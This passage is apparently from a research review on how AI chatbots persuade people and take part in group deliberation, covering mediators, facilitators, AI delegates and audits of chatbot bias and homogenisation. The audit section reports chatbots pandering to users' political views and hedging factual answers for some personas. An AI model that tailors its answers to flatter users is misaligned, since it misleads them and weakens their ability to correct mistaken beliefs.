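The accusation of bias made the correction 28 per cent less effective. Participants wrote more and argued back more, as if defending their party. They also became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, and less supportive of politicians who use AI to gather information on policy.

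One message warned about persuasion in general, and the other accused ChatGPT of favouring a rival party. A general warning may provoke less partisan resistance. But any warning that makes people discount everything a chatbot tells them also makes them discount its accurate arguments. If a warning halves every change of mind, and true and false arguments are equally persuasive, it does more good than harm only when more than half of the persuasion a person meets is misleading. That might be true of messages from a hostile government, but it is unlikely for a minister's usual chatbot, whose good advice the minister may already underuse.

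Restricting the chatbot to accurate claims is a more selective defence, because it mostly weakens arguments for false conclusions. However, an operator who wants to mislead people will leave the restriction out. A government could require it in the systems its ministers use, but cannot easily impose it on everyone who can download an open model.

### Advisers built to serve one ideology

A party or movement could build an adviser that always argues for its doctrine and offer it to its own supporters. These experiments suggest that such an adviser could supply convincing arguments at little cost, and that its users would struggle to notice the false ones. However, most of the experiments tried to change people's existing views or settle their doubts, while an ideological adviser would often talk to people who already agree with it.

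The number of arguments on each side may explain why this case is different. The minister in the earlier example knows four arguments for rationing and one against, so 80 per cent are in favour. If a chatbot told to oppose rationing adds nine new arguments against it, the share in favour falls to 29 per cent. If a chatbot told to support rationing adds nine in favour instead, the share rises only to 93 per cent. Nine new arguments move the minister much further in the first case because someone who already agrees can't move much further towards agreement.

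The second chatbot may still have done serious harm. Before the conversation, three new arguments against rationing would have balanced the minister's arguments for and against it, but afterwards it would take twelve. The minister's stated view has hardly changed, but it has become much harder to correct if it is wrong.

Some of the evidence fits this example. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive AI had its largest effect on people who initially disagreed. Walter's control chatbot tried to strengthen people's existing views, but few people became more extreme. Neither study tested whether hearing their own side's case made people harder to persuade afterward. In the conspiracy experiments, most people readily gave up their new belief when given counterevidence, but they had started out unsure and had held the belief for only a few minutes. Costello and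 colleagues name the entrenchment of existing believers as a subject for future work.

People who choose an ideological adviser may also be easier to persuade than people whom researchers assign to one. In the conspiracy experiments, participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and people presumably trust an adviser they picked because it shares their politics. A party could increase its adviser's influence by telling supporters that every other chatbot favours its opponents, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that such accusations make people resist correction. No experiment has yet combined a trusted partisan adviser with attacks on its rivals.

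*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) tested a milder version, in which participants checked headlines with a chatbot whose politics either matched or opposed their own. The researchers limited each chatbot to certain web sources but required it to include at least one fact-checking source where possible, which helped it reach correct verdicts. A movement that wanted its chatbot to protect its doctrine could drop that requirement.

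Little is known about the effects of repeated use. The effect of one conversation mostly fades, but daily conversations can renew it. Suppose each conversation moves someone by ten points and 40 per cent of the effect survives a month. The total would level off at about 17 points with one conversation a month, and at about 50 with one a week if the effect faded at the same rate. Real effects would probably be smaller, because the adviser would run out of new arguments, and larger only if users also stopped listening to anyone else. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides initial data on 770 Italians who had persuasive conversations with AI in four waves, but this is much less exposure than years of daily advice.

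A better test would let people choose an ideological adviser and then make a randomly selected half of them wait several months for access. At the end of the wait, researchers could show both halves the same strong evidence against their shared view. If the people who had used the adviser changed their views much less, and could not justify this with better evidence of their own, the adviser would have made them more fanatical, even if their answers on the original scale had never changed.

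## Experiments that bring AI into group discussion

In most chatbot experiments so far, each person talked to an AI alone and then filled in a questionnaire. But ministers who have consulted a chatbot still have to meet, and there they can correct each other's mistakes or spread them. Researchers have therefore begun to bring AI into the discussion itself, as a questioner, mediator, critic or delegate. The AI has often improved how people talk. There is less evidence that it improves what groups decide, and the benefits seem to depend on members starting with different views.

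### Questions before the meeting

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Haiwen Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that asks people questions before a group discussion. They assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, making people work to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Participants read a neutral briefing, gave their view and then did one of three activities for seven minutes. Some talked to the chatbot, which asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI. The rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then discussed their assigned policy by text in 391 groups of three, with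 no AI present.

Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. Their version rates each relevant message on seven scales: how fully the writer justifies a position, what kind of reasons they give, how much respect they show for groups of people, for others' demands and for counterarguments, whether they try to build agreement, and how much they engage with the conversation. A message like "I'm against it" scores low. One participant scored high by acknowledging that facial recognition has advantages, objecting that live scanning catches too many people, and proposing searches after a crime, with a warrant. A group's score is the average of its messages' scores.

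The groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so about 62 per cent of them scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. Written reflection did not detectably improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, perhaps because people who think alone mostly rehearse reasons for what they already believe.

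The improvement came from groups that contained both a supporter and an opponent of the policy, where it was 0.38. One-sided groups did not detectably benefit, but this is weak evidence that they don't benefit at all. Only 88 groups were one-sided, about 30 in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Most of these groups also discussed public broadcasting, so the topic may explain the result. A true lack of benefit would be a serious limitation, because like-minded groups tend to become more extreme.

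The chatbot does not seem to have steered people. Views moved by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale between the first survey and the last in all three conditions. But people who had talked to the chatbot changed their views more before they met (0.42 points, compared with 0.24 after the video) and less during the discussion. Changing views earlier could help ministers, who may find it harder to change their minds once they have taken a position in front of colleagues.

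The same language model that asked the questions also scored the messages, so it may have given higher scores to participants who picked up its way of arguing. Li and colleagues checked its ratings against another Google model's and had people check 108 messages, which makes a large distortion less likely. A more basic limitation is that the index measures the quality of talk but doesn't measure accuracy, so ministers could score well for respectful, well-justified arguments that all rest on the same wrong figure for gas storage.

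### Drafting a common statement

The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator, takes people's opinions as they are and looks for a statement they can all endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes its original experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants were in small groups, usually of five, but they wrote their opinions privately and never spoke to each other.

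The system uses two versions of Chinchilla, an older language model, one to draft statements and the other to predict members' votes. The researchers trained the first on drafts that earlier participants had rated highly and the second on earlier participants' rankings. The system counts the predicted votes using a rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. In the experiments, participants themselves also ranked the leading drafts and the revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

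In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and also wrote statements, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, whose statements were also shorter (105 words on average, against 126 for the AI's). Participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. They also preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of comparisons.

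Members' views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 percentage points (80 minus 20). Agreement rose by about eight points on average after mediation, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

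The system gave minority opinions at least proportional weight in the group's statements. The average minority was 29 per cent of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. Dissenters had less influence on other members than on the wording, since the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in only 20 to 26 per cent.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, in a virtual citizens' assembly that met three times in 2023. On five of nine questions, separate groups tended to shift their views in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The groups may have found the same good arguments, or the same system may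 have nudged them all. Groups that received more slanted statements moved slightly further in that direction, but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

The assembly heard no experts, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If everyone in a group believes the same falsehood, the system can write it into a statement that they all endorse.

### Learning or blandness

Suppose every minister endorses the statement "households and factories should share the burden of rationing fairly". Approval ratings would not show whether the ministers had learned from each other or had each read "fairly" as a description of their own plan.

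Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. In 60 per cent of cases, participants reported that their view had not changed, and in 67 per cent they said that the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. These figures must overlap, so in at least 27 per cent of cases a participant whose view had not changed still preferred the group's wording. That wording may have been better than their own, or just broad enough to include their view.

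Blandness may become a bigger problem in large groups. Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that a system designed to win approval from a large and varied population might produce short statements with little substance. They suggested dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, merging the statements from every ten tables, and then merging the ten results. Residents could check the text at each stage, but each merger could also lose detail.

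Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that the published results cannot show whether participants reasoned together or the AI found wording that nobody minded. A different measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, might. Before and after a discussion, each person rates a list of considerations, such as "factories provide jobs", and ranks the policy options. For each pair of people, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings (c) and between their rankings (p). The index for the group is

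1 − 2 × the average of |c − p| over all pairs

Two ministers who disagree as much about the options as about the considerations (c = −0.5 and p = −0.5) score 1. Two who agree on most considerations but rank the options quite differently (c = 0.6 and p = 0.1) score 0. A vague statement could win everyone's approval without raising this score. But the index measures only consistency, so ministers who reason consistently from the same false figure can also score 1.

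Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends that AI look for agreement among statements people have written themselves, instead of writing the agreement for them. The result would then contain only statements that someone wrote and meant, but those statements may not include a workable compromise.

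### Facilitators and devil's advocates

Researchers use "hidden profile" tasks to test whether AI helps groups decide correctly. Some facts are known to every member and others to only one, and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. A cabinet faces this problem when only the energy minister has spoken to the pipeline engineer. Groups usually do badly at these tasks, because they spend most of their time on what everyone already knows.

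Two large experiments added an AI facilitator to such groups and got different results. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) asked groups to choose a city for a sporting event. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked groups to choose a candidate for a university post. The AI did not have access to the right answer in either experiment.

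| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281, of five people | 138, of three people |
| AI model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When it wrote | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When it rated a message as useful enough |
| What it did | Drew everyone in and kept track of pros and cons | Summarised, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate |
| What members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city | Three different candidates |
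| Effect on the decision | Not significant | Right in 56.5% of groups, against 32.6% without AI |

Alsobay and colleagues' AI got people to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members, but it did not significantly improve the groups' choices. Human facilitators, who were ordinary participants and not professionals, also had no significant effect on the choices.

The second experiment may have succeeded because its model was newer and its interventions were better timed. It may also have succeeded because its groups started out disagreeing. In the first experiment, every group member received facts that favoured the same second-best city, so they had little reason to question each other. In the second, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so they had to compare what they knew to settle the argument. The questioner also helped only groups that disagreed.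 If initial disagreement explains the second experiment's success, an AI facilitator will help a cabinet least when its ministers all arrive with the same mistaken view, but neither experiment varied the initial disagreement to test this.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The AI more than quadrupled the odds that a group would vote unanimously, whether or not for the best candidate. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a third member agreeing with two who had already found the right answer. One result fits this explanation. In half of the groups with AI, each member had an assistant that the others could not see. These groups were right exactly as often as those with a shared facilitator (26 of 46), yet they revealed an average of only 1.9 of six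 possible private facts about the best candidate, compared with 2.3 in groups with a shared facilitator and 1.7 in groups without AI. Counting how many individuals voted correctly would help show how much of the improvement came from added agreement.

The AI also played devil's advocate by suggesting another option when a group agreed quickly without considering alternatives. Most participants received such a message, but the experiment did not test its effect separately from the summaries and prompts.

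*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tests a similar function on its own. In two randomised trials, groups of four or five people discussed for ten minutes whether AI should be used in healthcare, and a bot added arguments that nobody had yet raised. The range of arguments grew even when the bot was labelled as an AI. Such a bot could help the like-minded ministers who pooled ten arguments for rationing and only one against, if they took its arguments seriously.

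In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents had to agree on a shared description. People were less willing to adopt a partner's wording if they thought the partner was an AI, but this reluctance was weaker in groups with a high proportion of agents. A single AI critic may therefore be easy to ignore, while several could have much more influence, whether or not their arguments are good.

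### Sending an AI delegate

A minister who sends an AI delegate to a meeting saves time but misses the chance to be persuaded by the others there. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, compared delegating to an AI with taking part oneself. Each of the 746 American participants went through three procedures in random order, on different AI policy topics. In each procedure, the task was to divide a budget among four priorities. When the topic was privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

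In one procedure, the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an AI interviewed the participant and then joined such a discussion on their behalf. In the third, an AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when the AI wrote the policy alone.

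Participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an AI agent took part for them. The difference is statistically significant but small. It is unclear how much of either change was learning, because people rarely divide a budget exactly the same way twice and no group answered twice without a procedure in between. No one in the experiment talked to another person, so a minister who delegates could lose more than these figures suggest if the alternative is a conversation with colleagues who have their own experience and private information.

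Simulations that Anthis and colleagues ran beforehand give a reason to worry about bland agreement. In 1,000 deliberations, agents representing fictional people wrote policies for governing swarms of AI agents and agreed at the earliest possible point every time. The fictional people were easily satisfied with the text. The researchers switched to budgets because money spent on one priority is not available for another, so vague wording could no longer hide disagreements. A cabinet could use the same check by asking ministers who have endorsed a statement to divide the remaining gas between households and factories.

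Another set of 5,947 simulated deliberations tested what gives an agent influence. The group's budget ended up closer to a person's wishes if their agent had instructions to write more, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did agents built on Claude Opus 5. Agents built on Mistral Large had less influence than those built on the other four models. A minister with a better model and more aggressive instructions could therefore get more of what they want without having better reasons. One participant in the human experiment felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

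### When AIs deliberate with each other

Delegation also requires AI systems to deliberate well among themselves, which they seem able to do when a question has a right answer. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a chat room and told them to try to reach a consensus in at most ten rounds of short messages. The models estimated how many disks were in a jar, judged whether a conference had accepted research papers, looked for harmful behaviour in records of AI agents' work, and forecast the 2026 football World Cup.

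In all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate on average than the mean of the three models' opening answers. Individual models also improved. Their estimates of the disks were typically off by a factor of about 3 before the discussion and 2.5 after it. Showing the models each other's numbers without letting them talk helped less. Across 44 World Cup questions, the groups' combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket prices, although the models had no information from roughly the year before the tournament.

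The benefit depended on using different models. The researchers also tested three copies of the same model on the disks and the papers, and talking gave the copies no significant advantage over averaging their separate answers. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they have little to correct in each other. The mixed groups did not always beat their best member. Google's model alone was more accurate than the group on the disks and the football, and Anthropic's was on the papers. But nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best at each task, and using a mixed group avoids having to guess.

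AI groups did much worse on questions of value. Flechtner analyses 1,980 simulations with groups of five agents, using models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had discussed. The agents held a discussion in two thirds of the simulations and only answered a survey twice in the rest. The table compares the discussions with human ones.

| | AI groups | Human groups |
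|---|---|---|
| Quality of talk, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Average distance between members' answers, before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that distance | +0.3 to +0.4 | −1.2 |

The agents' discussions scored about as high as those of people in a European deliberative poll on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents' reasons and preferences became only slightly more consistent, and the confidence interval for that gain includes zero. The agents did best on a concrete question about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. They became less consistent on Swiss healthcare reform and on a policy on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

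The agents also had little disagreement to resolve, since their views began about a third as far apart as people's. Mixing model families raised the distance to only about 9.5. In a small pilot, agents with profiles based on real assembly members started 27.7 apart, further than people do, but their consistency still did not improve.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI groups, which had only two rounds of discussion, whereas citizens' assemblies typically meet for days and question experts. It is still a reason for caution in interpreting the questioner experiment, because the AI groups matched people on quality of talk but reasoned together much less well. A high score on the Discourse Quality Index is therefore weak evidence that a group has reasoned well together.

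The two studies are compatible because a better estimate can correct a model's miscount of the disks, but no such correction exists for a group deciding how much hardship households should bear. Ministers might reasonably have several different models debate a forecast of gas supplies, and then discuss among themselves who should go without gas.

### Whether people accept AI in deliberation

Public bodies have begun to use such systems. For example, the technology office of Washington, DC, deployed an AI-assisted discussion platform called Deliberation.io in 2025, according to Anthis and colleagues. Even if these systems work, citizens and ministers may not accept them.

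In experiments, most people tolerate an AI in the discussion, though they do not always see a benefit. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money between charities. Their average satisfaction was 4.5 both without a facilitator and with either of two versions of an AI facilitator, and they felt about equally well heard in all three conditions. Participants in Córdova and colleagues' experiment rated the shared facilitator as more usable than the private assistants.

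People are more divided about being represented by an AI. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study mostly thought their agent had described their opinions accurately, but they split evenly on whether they would prefer agents to a discussion with other people. Four in five were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate the system to gain undue influence.

Acceptance of a decision matters most when it goes against people. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) had 181 Americans vote on proposals such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, then told all of them that they had lost. Before the vote, an AI had interviewed some of them aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some also saw a map of other participants' predicted positions and could listen to recordings of their experiences.

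Among people who had not been interviewed, those who saw the map trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and reported understanding it better, by 0.77. Among people who had been interviewed, the map raised trust by only about 0.18, perhaps because they had invested more in the process and took losing harder. Being interviewed made people feel more heard. The map led people to accept the decision more readily, but it did not detectably change what they thought of the proposals.

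But the researchers had fixed the result. For each participant, they selected profiles whose average position was on the opposite side, so that the map would match the announced defeat. The recordings were real, but people came to trust an outcome that no genuine vote had produced. A government could use the same display to make an unfair decision look legitimate. Some participants who had not seen the map asked for vote tallies and the arguments on the other side. Outsiders who could check such tallies against the votes people cast would catch a fixed result that they would miss from the recordings alone.

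## Audits of what AI advisers say, and evidence that people come to think alike

Two ministers who consult the same chatbot about gas rationing cannot tell whether it gave them the same advice unless they compare its answers. Researchers test for such differences with an audit, in which they send a chatbot the same questions from users who seem to hold different views and compare the answers. They can reveal a user's politics in the conversation itself or, as Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) did in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, in the memory and custom instructions that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next. Software can play the users, so an audit can cover thousands of conversations cheaply. But audits show only what chatbots write, so researchers need experiments with human participants to find out what people come to believe.

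### An audit that found pandering

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, audited ChatGPT-4o and Grok. A DeepSeek model played five American personas, ranging from a populist right-wing activist to a progressive left-wing one, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone. The personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots, arguing from their ideology without stating it. The researchers ran each combination of persona and tone 100 times.

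According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations and recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. Book recommendations also differed by politics. Grok recommended conservative authors to the most conservative persona over 90 per cent of the time, and to the most liberal less than 4 per cent of the time.

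The 60 to 90 per cent figure probably overstates how often the chatbots gave in. The personas had instructions to win the argument, and to end the chat with one codeword if they had convinced the chatbot and another if they decided they never could. Each persona therefore judged its own success, and may have counted polite, partial agreement as a win. A chatbot could also agree with both sides without contradicting itself. On vaccines, for example, the right-wing activist argued that individuals have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal argued that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety.

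Factual questions are a stricter test. After each conversation, Bisbee and colleagues asked the chatbot the same set of questions, and it could still draw on everything the persona had written.

| Question | ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|
| Did many illegal immigrants vote in the 2020 US presidential election? | A clear denial about 60–70% of the time for the most conservative persona, and over 85% for centrists and liberals |
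| Do vaccines do more harm than good? | "No" almost every time, for every persona |
| What is the main cause of global warming? | Natural causes rarely mentioned, with no pattern by persona |

ChatGPT adapted its answer only on the election question. Even there, it gave conservatives the same fact and mostly softened the denial, for example by acknowledging "concerns" before stating that investigations had found no evidence. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt where they can hedge, and keep to the consensus where hedging would look like misinformation.

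The researchers describe their estimates as a likely upper bound, because few real users express an ideology as clearly and consistently as the personas did. They also examined 7,674 real political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (only conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 higher. But people often repeat each other's terms while disagreeing, so shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of pandering than a changed conclusion.

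Cen, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses about elections, suggested as a remedy that chatbots begin with a fairly generic answer and add depth as the conversation continues (Fortune, 2025). This would delay the tailoring but might not prevent it, because in Bisbee and colleagues' audit the chatbots' text grew modestly closer to the persona's as the conversation went on.

### An analysis that found moderation

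John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. All the chatbots he tested nudged users away from the most extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. The pattern held even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism, according to a passage quoted in From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026).

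The way Burn-Murdoch scored the conversations could explain much of the conflict. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), says that the users were language models, half of which had received beliefs drawn from survey data. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's final view with a fixed formula:

final view = 0.8 × the user's first view + 0.2 × the chatbot's view

This formula assumes that users move towards the chatbot's answer. Suppose two users start at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how far apart they end up, depending on how much the chatbot adapts its answer to each of them.

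| How far the chatbot adapts to the user | Distance between its two answers | Distance between the users afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 8 |
| 28% of the way | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| 90% of the way | 9 | 9.8 |
| Completely | 10 | 10 |

The second row uses roughly the strongest pandering that Botas and colleagues measured. Users move closer together in every case except complete pandering, and they could move apart only if the chatbot's answers differed more than their own views do. A chatbot that adapts 90 per cent of the way would therefore appear to flatter users in Bisbee and colleagues' audit and to moderate them in Burn-Murdoch's.

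Experiments with people give the formula mixed support. In a study of mostly economic and social decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by about a fifth, as the formula predicts for a chatbot that does not pander. But Hewitt and colleagues found hardly any change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans on policy proposals.

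The personas and the questions probably contributed to the conflict too. A persona instructed to win an argument presses a chatbot harder than most survey respondents would. A survey question about a specific policy also forces a choice, whereas the personas' broader arguments let a chatbot agree with something on each side. Neither audit varied these features, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. But Bisbee and colleagues have published their conversations, so someone could rate the chatbots' replies on a scale and apply Burn-Murdoch's formula to them. If the personas then appeared to move closer together, that would show that scoring alone can reverse the result.

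Another dispute concerns what counts as extreme. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that Burn-Murdoch took his data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. After an exchange with him on social media, the blog From Arse to Elbow concluded that the questions were designed to bring out differences between the parties, and that the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. If so, some of the "extreme" users whom the chatbots made more moderate were ordinary Democrats.

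The same survey can also make chatbots look far from moderate. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models by telling them to pretend to be American voters and give one-word answers to 46 of the survey's questions. GPT-4o scored as more liberal than the average strong Democrat. When the models instead voted on bills before Congress, most landed between the two parties on the main partisan scale. Many models also combined strongly liberal answers on some topics with strongly conservative ones on others, which cancel out in an average. A finding that a chatbot is "centrist" is therefore a poor guide to its advice on a particular issue.

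### How similar different models' answers are

Chatbots often give strikingly similar answers when users don't reveal their views. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each request. They report detailed results for 25 models.

To compare the answers, they used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase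 "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but comparing them with the 0.8 exaggerates how unusual it is, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a better baseline from the original answers by comparing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that likened time to a river and one that likened it to a thief.

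| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| Same request, same model | Usually above 0.8 | 61% |

The 61 per cent comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues used a setting meant to increase variety. Answers from the same model thus exceed 0.8 in similarity two to three times as often as answers with different ideas, so some real repetition remains. The evidence that different models converge is weaker, because the average similarity between their answers starts at 0.71, about what one would expect from answers with different ideas.

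Counting the ideas in the answers gives a clearer result, at least for one request, which asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had reported that the answers formed two clusters, one around rivers and the other around weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of those answers, from 43 models, and found that 90 per cent mentioned a river and only 3 per cent mentioned weaving. The answers were therefore even more alike than Jiang and colleagues had described, although time was among the least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested with their own set of models.

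People might be just as repetitive, because they have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from people online but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Metaphors are also very different from policy advice. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) studied opinions, using 100 questions on subjects such as economic systems and social norms. Giving the model an occupation in one sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", widened the range of opinions in all seven models. The increase was 2.5 times that from the best of several simple alternatives, which included an instruction to consider diverse perspectives. Long biographies added little more. A minister could apply this by asking a chatbot to answer the same question as a nurse, as a factory manager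 and as a pensioner. The answers would include a wider range of opinions, but they would not show what real nurses or pensioners think.

Commercial chatbots also differ more on politics than their similar prose suggests. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* describes a Washington Post test of the models behind six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to a summary by the news site AInauten, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its responses, while more than 90 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses included arguments from both sides. Two ministers who use different products may therefore get quite different arguments, even though Hewitt and colleagues found that six models changed users' views to a similar extent.

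### Whether people follow

Similar answers make people think alike only if people adopt them. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters who discussed political issues with a chatbot became up to five percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference. The chatbot had no instructions to persuade them. People who followed the news closely or knew language models well were no less affected.

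Even a short factual summary can shift opinions slightly. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read either Wikipedia entries or GPT-4o summaries about two events in American history, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57.

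The difference was 2.5 per cent of the scale. The AI summaries were accurate, so it came from framing, tone and emphasis. The researchers deliberately chose obscure events, because people with firm opinions would have been harder to move. Daniel Karell, the senior author, thinks the effects could accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but the experiment did not test this.

Readers' average view can shift without their views becoming more alike. If every reader moves up by 0.1, their views are as far apart as before. Wikipedia also gives everyone the same text, so switching from it to a chatbot replaces one shared source with another. Views would be more likely to converge if people who used to read different newspapers all began to ask the same chatbot.

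The experiment also shows how tailored summaries could push people apart. When the researchers told GPT-4o to write with a liberal slant, readers of all political leanings became more liberal. Summaries with a conservative slant significantly changed only conservatives' opinions. If a chatbot gave liberals and conservatives the slant they each preferred, liberals would become more liberal and conservatives more conservative, even though every sentence they read was true.

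### From similar writing to similar thinking

The best evidence of convergence is about how people write. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review research on style, perspective and reasoning. AI-written text varies less in style and vocabulary than human text, which makes it harder to infer anything about the author. AI-written college application essays resemble those of affluent applicants and differ less from one another than human-written ones do. Writing on Reddit and in scientific journals has also become less varied in style, which Sourati and colleagues attribute to the use of language models.

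This decline may not mean that people have started to write alike. Chatbots wrote or edited some of the text in these posts and articles, and a growing share of such text would reduce variety even if everyone's unaided writing stayed the same. Changes in who uses Reddit or in what journals accept could also contribute.

The review's evidence on perspectives comes mainly from studies of what models write, which find that models tend to reproduce mainstream opinions and Western cultural assumptions. When researchers tell a model to answer as a member of some group, it often captures the group's average view but not the range of views within it. These studies show what views users are likely to read, but they don't measure how many users adopt them.

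The claim that reasoning itself is becoming standardised is mostly an inference. Sourati and colleagues argue that models reason in explicit, linear steps, and that heavy use of them may discourage people from thinking intuitively or by association. They also argue that a model that offers the same suggestions to millions of people may displace ideas they would have had on their own. Both mechanisms are plausible, but similar prose is poor evidence for either, because a minister can have a chatbot polish a memo whose argument is the minister's own, and two memos in very different styles can take their argument from the same chatbot.

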